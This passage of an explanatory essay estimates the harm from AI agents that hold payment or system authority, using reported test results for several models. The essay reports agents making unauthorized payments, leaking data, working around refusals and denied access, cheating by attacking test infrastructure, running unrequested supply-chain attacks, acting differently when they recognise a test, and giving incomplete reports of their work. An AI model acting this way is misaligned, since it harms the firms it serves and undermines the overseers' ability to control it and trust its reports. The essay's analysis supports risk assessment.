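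| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

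The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. Such an instruction does not change H(A), but it can greatly reduce how often the agent attempts a forbidden payment. The newer model did even better. With the policy in place, destructive actions, the kind of harm in the famous incidents, disappeared from the results. Unauthorized payments and leaks became rarer but still occurred, and these are the hardest acts to prevent by narrowing authority.

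A rate measured on deliberately hard tasks is difficult to turn into a forecast for an ordinary firm. If 4.3 percent of the invoice agent's 200 monthly payments were unauthorized, at $5,000 each, the firm would lose about $43,000 a month and should stop using the agent at once. If the rate on ordinary payments were a hundredth of the rate on OpenAI's test tasks, the firm would lose about one payment a year, or $430 a month on average, which is far less than the $5,000 it would save in clerical work. We can't tell from the test which case is closer to the truth.

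### The same models on different tests

The system card also covers narrower tests of whether models respect restrictions. In one, OpenAI counted any attempt to retry an action that an automated reviewer had just refused, or to get around the refusal. In another, the agent had met a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. A third used very hard security exercises in which the model could cheat by attacking part of the test's infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra never did this, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 percent). OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that normally surround the models.

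The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking. It gave models a security test inside a simulation and looked for attacks on targets outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had requested these attacks. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, separate safeguards that normally block such activity.

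| Test and what counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench: any listed overstep | About 15% | Not tested |
| OpenAI: trying to get around a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: trying to get around a warning or denied access | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacking the test's infrastructure to cheat | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completing an attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

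The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 5 to 64 percent, so q evidently depends on the task, the surrounding software and what counts as harmful. A firm therefore needs figures for work like its own, because it can't look up its agent's q in a published table.

The reversal between OpenAI's results and AISI's may partly reflect ability. Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, so an older model might score zero because it gave up or failed. If so, an improvement that makes a model more useful to security staff can also raise its rate of serious oversteps, even when its inclination to overstep hasn't changed. But AISI also found some differences in conduct. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet.

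GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the simulated user refused any overstep the agent proposed, and asking was associated with better conduct. An agent's questions protect a firm only if someone who understands them answers. An out-of-office message or a hurried "do what you think best" could do more harm than no reply.

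### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in reporting its work to users, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

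Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorized behavior. An agent that abandons a job at the first error message is of little use, but one that looks for a way around a broken link may also look for a way around an access restriction. Some dispositions, like some kinds of authority, may serve both good and bad uses, which would make it harder to train an agent to be both useful and safe. The trade-off isn't rigid, though, since GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests.

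The decision is mildly encouraging, since OpenAI found the problem and gave up a planned release because of it. It is also evidence that a newer model can be worse at staying within its authorization. A firm that lets its agent upgrade automatically shouldn't assume the new model will behave at least as well as the old one.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for release by mid-November. According to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognizing that it was in a test. Incomplete reports would weaken the invoice firm's evening check if whoever does it relies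 on the agent's own summary of the day.

Selection also makes published results harder to interpret. If a company releases only models that pass its tests, every released model will look good on them, including any that passed by luck or because they recognized the test. This problem doesn't arise when an outside body runs the tests and the company doesn't use the results to choose the model, which is one reason to give AISI's simulation some weight despite its artificial setting.

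### Mistakes at a thousand actions a day

An agent whose goals exactly match its principal's can still do damage by mistake. AuthorizationBench suggests that an agent's competence has little to do with whether it stays within its authorization. Three of the four models completed about 95 percent of the tasks, but across the 24 configurations there was no correlation between completing tasks and staying within the authorization. GLM 5.3 completed nearly every task and had the highest rates of completing a task while exceeding its authorization.

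Suppose that an agent makes one damaging mistake in every 10,000 actions. If it takes 1,000 actions a day, then it makes

1,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.1

damaging mistakes a day, or one every ten days on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a month of 30 working days is about 95 percent. An error rate that sounds negligible for a single action is therefore not negligible for an agent that works quickly.

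If a single mistake can cost at most $50,000, the expected harm is at most 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000 a day. The firm can lower this by making mistakes rarer or by limiting the damage from each one.

| Change | Average time between mistakes | Largest loss from one mistake | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | $50,000 | $5,000 a day |
| Error rate cut tenfold | 100 days | $50,000 | $500 a day |
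| Worst-case harm cut tenfold | 10 days | $5,000 | $500 a day |
| Both cut tenfold | 100 days | $5,000 | $50 a day |

Most mistakes do less damage than the worst one, so actual losses should be smaller. The effects of the two improvements multiply, so a firm that has made one still has good reason to make the other.

Cutting either the error rate or the worst-case loss tenfold gives the same limit on expected harm, but a firm with $30,000 in reserve should prefer to cut the worst case. It can survive several losses of $5,000, but a single loss of $50,000 could bankrupt it. A lower worst case is also easier to confirm. A bank can tell the firm today that it will refuse any payment above $5,000. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 actions without a damaging mistake, which takes 30 days at 1,000 a day. To confirm a rate below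 one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 such actions, or 300 days.

Even those trials are reliable only if mistakes are independent, and an agent's mistakes often won't be. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format may misread it on every invoice from that supplier. Suppose mistakes come in batches of 100, once every 1,000 days on average. The long-run rate is still one in 10,000 actions, but a 30-day trial would miss the problem about 97 percent of the time. When a batch did occur, the agent would make 100 mistakes before the evening check. A limit on the day's total losses would help, but a limit on each payment would let all 100 through.

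The number of damaging mistakes also depends on how much work the agent does. A firm that finds its new agent ten times as reliable will be tempted to give it ten times as much to do. At 10,000 actions a day and one damaging mistake in 100,000, the agent is back to one every ten days. The firm is no safer than before, though the extra work may well make the arrangement worthwhile.

### What a good test result can establish

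People who favor structural safety conclude that behavioral tests can't bound the worst case. This is true by definition for H(A), since passing a test doesn't change what the granted authority permits. OpenAI makes a related point about its own results, warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra will respect every restriction in other settings.

A defender can reply that a firm mostly needs to know expected harm, and that testing is the ordinary way to estimate how often something goes wrong. This works tolerably well for frequent, modest losses, such as duplicate payments, because the firm soon has enough experience to correct a bad estimate, but it works badly for rare, enormous ones. The corporate treasury that saves $50,000 a month would cover a $50 million theft only if it happened no more than once in 1,000 months. To be 95 percent confident that its agent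 is at least that reliable, the treasury would need about 250 years without a theft.

The treasury could save time by running thousands of simulated months at once, but the agent might behave differently in a simulation. Suppose it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but attempts something harmful in 1 percent of the cases it believes are real. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1 percent, while the rate in real work would be 1 percent if the agent never mistook that work for a test. Tests can also overstate the rate, because an agent that believes nothing is real may think an attack is harmless. AISI named the agent's awareness of being tested as the main limitation of its simulation. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, it concluded only that such harmful behavior was possible outside a simulation.

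Persistent attackers are another difficulty. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is much harder to hijack, but a patient attacker with a new idea still has a reasonable chance of success.

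Tests can rule an agent out for a job more easily than they can approve one. A rate of 29.2 percent proves that the behavior occurs under some conditions, which is enough reason to add a safeguard before using the model in similar work, but a rate of zero shows only that the testers didn't find it. Tests can also help a firm choose between two agents that would have the same authority, though the ranking may reverse on a different task.

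It can still be reasonable to rely on alignment and competence for moderate sums. Under the tightest cap, the invoice agent pays for itself if it causes a $50,000 loss less than once every ten months on average. A few years of supervised work could give the firm fair evidence about whether losses are that rare. The treasury can't get comparable evidence. If its agent chooses the recipients of $50 million a day, the treasury is relying on a judgment about the model that no feasible amount of ordinary experience could confirm.

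### Access that nobody granted

A limit on authority works regardless of what the agent wants, but only if the agent stays within it. In 2026 several laboratories reported agents that had gained access nobody granted them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases found by independent testers. AISI had already reported that every model it tested in its cyber evaluations sometimes attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

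H(A) doesn't cover such cases, because it counts only behavior that the grant permits. Let u be the chance on a given day that the agent gets past its limits, and let H* be the most it could then do. The earlier limit on expected harm needs another term:

expected harm ≤ q × H(A(t)) + u × H*.

For the invoice agent, H(A(t)) is $50,000 and H* might be the whole $20 million in the account. If the agent attempts something harmful one day in a hundred, the first term is $500 a day. The second term is also $500 a day if the agent gets past the cap one day in 40,000. A very small chance of escape can thus add as much expected loss as the harm that the cap permits. The total of $1,000 a day is still far below the $200,000 a day that the firm could expect to lose with the same agent and no cap.

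These cases give less support to the sufficiency claim than they seem to. An agent that breaks into another company has gone beyond what its task needed, so the damage isn't evidence that the needed authority was dangerous. The cases do support the argument's conclusion, but for a different reason: agents can cause harm by exceeding the authority their task needs, which would be true even if no useful task required dangerous authority. The agent that summarizes published council minutes is still a counterexample to the claim that every valuable task requires dangerous authority, but its harmlessness now also depends on its being unable or unwilling to leave the page.

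The line between granted and ungranted access isn't always clear, as with the token at PocketOS. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than they needed. An agent allowed to set permissions can expand other programs' authority without bypassing any controls, so a firm should count that power as part of what it has granted.

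A supporter of structural safety can fairly answer that if the agent can get past a limit, the limit was weak and should be strengthened. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The security tests also gave models a reason to attack something, which an invoice agent doesn't ordinarily have. The value of u also depends heavily on who enforces the limit. If the payment cap is a setting on a server the agent maintains, the agent may only need to edit a file, but if the bank enforces the cap, the agent has to defeat the bank's security or deceive its staff.

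But u also depends on the agent's ability. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects sandboxing and monitoring may be needed to prevent harm, and warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Greater competence can reduce mistakes but increase the danger from an agent that tries to escape. Suppose the invoice firm upgrades to a model that attempts something harmful half as often, one day in 200, but gets past the cap one day in 10,000 because it is more skillful. The expected harm is now at most $250 + $2,000, or $2,250 a day, more than twice the earlier figure. The firm would have to strengthen the cap to make the better-behaved model the safer one.
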